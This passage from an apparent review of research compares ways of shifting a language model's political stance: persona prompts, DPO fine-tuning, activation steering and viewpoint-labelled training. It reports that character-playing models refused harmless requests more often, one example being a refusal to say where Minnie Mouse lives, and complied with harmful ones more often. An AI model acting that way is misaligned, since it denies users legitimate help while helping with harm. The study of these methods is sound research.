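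Luz de Araujo and colleagues found such side effects at the start of their conversations, when the characters were strongest. Models playing a character complied with harmful requests more often than the default assistant did, and also refused harmless ones more often. In conversations about the character itself, refusals of harmless requests became more common as the conversation went on. After 102 rounds of such a conversation, the researchers asked Gemini, playing a sarcastic teenager, for Minnie Mouse's home address, and it replied that it wasn't some Disney character's personal assistant. After 102 rounds without a character, it explained where the cartoons place her home.

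The characters also made the models worse at following precise instructions, such as a rule to use at least four different conjunctions. As the characters faded, the models' willingness to help with harmful requests fell back towards the default level. An operator may therefore have to choose between a character that lasts and a model that otherwise behaves as usual.

Extra traits can be hard to foresee. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers encouraged a group of models to debate, and the models' assigned personas became less stable. Bućan and colleagues wrote personas about economics and government, and these also moved models towards traditional social views. Operators have to notice an unwanted trait before they can add a second instruction to suppress it.

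### What the model never learned

An instruction can't bring out knowledge the model doesn't have. To give the best case for a position, a model needs to know the arguments for it. If its training text contained few of them, it may write an answer that looks balanced but makes a weak case for that position. Most readers would not notice a missing argument unless they already knew it.

The evidence for this is indirect. The smallest Gemma model didn't respond to political personas at all, and Claude may have been good at answering for Reddit forums from their names alone because it was trained on more of their text. Gurgurov and colleagues found that models failed to give usable answers to political questions much more often in some languages than in others. For Llama 3.1 8B, such failures were nearly 60 times as common in Russian as in English. They suggest that the model had less training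 data in some languages. But the amount of text can't be the whole reason, because the model failed almost as often in Spanish as in Russian, though Meta lists Spanish as a supported language, and it rarely failed in Slovenian, which is not on the list.

A better test would remove one side's arguments from a pretraining corpus, train a model on the rest, and ask it to argue for that side. None of the pretraining experiments did this. An operator can fill some gaps by adding the missing facts to the prompt or letting the model search the web, but only if they know what is missing.

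### Training on one side's answers

When instructions aren't enough, operators can change the model itself by fine-tuning it. Rozado showed that this works in English by creating left- and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) tested whether the effect carries over to other languages.

They used DPO on two small assistant models, Phi-3.5 (3 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos written in English, and showed the model each one with the answer options in both orders, for a total of 20,000 examples. For the right-wing version, training favoured agreement with right-wing statements and disagreement with left-wing ones. Half of the favoured answers were therefore "agree" and half "disagree", so a model couldn't succeed by agreeing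 with everything.

The training moved both models' answers in the intended direction on most policies, in German, French, Spanish and Italian as well as English. The only significant difference between languages was in the right-wing Llama's answers on the welfare state. The shift to the right was much larger than the shift to the left, as one would expect of models that already leaned left.

Fine-tuning changed the models' free writing less than their multiple-choice answers. When Weeber and colleagues asked for opinionated summaries on subjects such as privatisation, almost all the versions still leaned left, including those trained on right-wing answers, though these leaned less. Fine-tuning can therefore leave part of a disposition in place, as instructions can.

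The transfer between languages may also be limited. All five languages are Western European, and the models gave similar answers in them before any political training. Gurgurov and colleagues compared 14 languages and found significant differences in every model, with Turkish and Slovenian answers often closer to the centre than English ones. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) also found that stance varied considerably by language, although many of its scores were not clearly different from neutral. English training might have a weaker effect on answers in Turkish or Amharic.

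Weeber and colleagues found that the trained models gave usable answers about as often as before, but did not test their other abilities or how long the effect lasts. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects carry over between conversations without repeated instructions. Further training may undo them, as it did in the film review experiment by Ji and colleagues. The drift in long programming sessions suggests that trained habits can also weaken within a conversation.

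### Adding a political direction to the model's activity

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Gurgurov and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts through the model and trained a simple classifier on each attention head to tell the two apart. The best head allowed 90% accuracy. For each of the 256 most informative heads, a quarter of the total, they computed a direction

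v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the head's average activity on the two kinds of text. While the model answered questions, they added α · σ · v to the head's output. Here σ is how much the head's activity normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength.

With α = 25, the model's political compass scores moved towards the chosen side under all 11 prompt wordings. Directions computed from English text also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same internal features for politics in several languages, which would also help explain why fine-tuning in English carries over to other languages.

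The side effects were severe in some languages. The table shows the average number of statements, out of 62, to which the model gave no usable answer.

| Language | No steering | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

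Under liberal steering in Turkish, the model failed on more than half of the test, so its score is based on fewer than 30 statements. This is probably because the steering was so strong. At α = 25, it shifts each head's output by 25 times its normal variation, far outside the range the rest of the network was trained on. In the experiment with 4chan text, strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

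Steering stops when the operator stops adding the direction. While it is on, it acts on every token, so it should not fade as a conversation grows. Gurgurov and colleagues did not test this, because they asked only single questions. They also tested only one model, on one questionnaire with fixed answers. Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers.

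### Labelling the viewpoint

Both of these methods push a model towards a side. A developer who wants neutrality but has only partisan training data could tell the model which viewpoint each example represents. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer political requests, writing from four editorial viewpoints that ranged from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. By design, progressive requests got strong answers from progressive viewpoints and weak ones from conservative viewpoints, and conservative requests got the reverse.

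During training, a label before each request described the viewpoint behind the answer. The researchers then tested the model with a label it had never seen, "UNBIASED", and a description of equal rigour towards all sides. The idea resembles the mixture account. If the model learns how the label changes the answer, it may be able to work out what an unbiased author would write, despite seeing no such author in this training.

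They used Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of opposing requests and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the model treated both sides equally well.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with labels in random order | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No extra training, told to be unbiased | 82.0% | 8.7% |

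Correct labels raised even-handedness by 15 points. Random labels had no effect, so the gain came from what the labels meant, not from the extra words. But the original model, given the same instruction and no partisan training, did much better than any of the trained versions. Relative to that model, the labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost to partisan training. The labelled model's one clear advantage was that it rarely refused.

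For a developer with a reasonably even-handed model, a plain instruction was the better choice in this test. Labels are more useful to someone who has to train on slanted material. Claude models both wrote the training answers and did the judging, which may have favoured the trained versions, and Harris and colleagues treat the results as directional. In their other experiment, on flattery in arithmetic, the model failed to learn from the labels in three of nine training runs. The researchers did not test whether the effect survives long conversations or later training.

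### Comparing the methods

No study has compared all these methods on the same model and test, so the comparison below draws on different models and tasks. A dagger (†) marks a cell that lacks good evidence, usually because researchers tested something other than politics or only one small model.

| Method | Reach | Durability | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Most of the political scale when it names a side, less certain for neutrality. Indirect associations may remain.† | Ends when the operator deletes it. Personas fade over long conversations, but political instructions are untested.† | A few sentences of text | Unrequested traits, and weaker performance on other instructions |
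| Activation steering | Questionnaire answers in five languages, in one small model† | Ends when the operator turns it off. Long conversations are untested.† | About 2,600 labelled texts and access to the model's internal activity | Many unusable answers in some languages, and worse prediction of ordinary text when strong |
| Fine-tuning | Questionnaire answers in five Western European languages, with less effect on free writing | Carries over between conversations. Later training may undo it.† | Thousands of examples, and a single processor for a small model | Uneven data makes a model less even-handed. Effects on other abilities are mostly untested.† |
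| Changes to pretraining text | Can shift answers about a government or an AI's conduct. The left-right balance of a chatbot is untested.† | Most of the effect survived post-training in one experiment and little of it in another | About 20,000 chip-hours to train one small model from scratch, and less to continue training an existing one | Filtering can remove useful knowledge along with unwanted text. The effects of political filtering are unknown.† |
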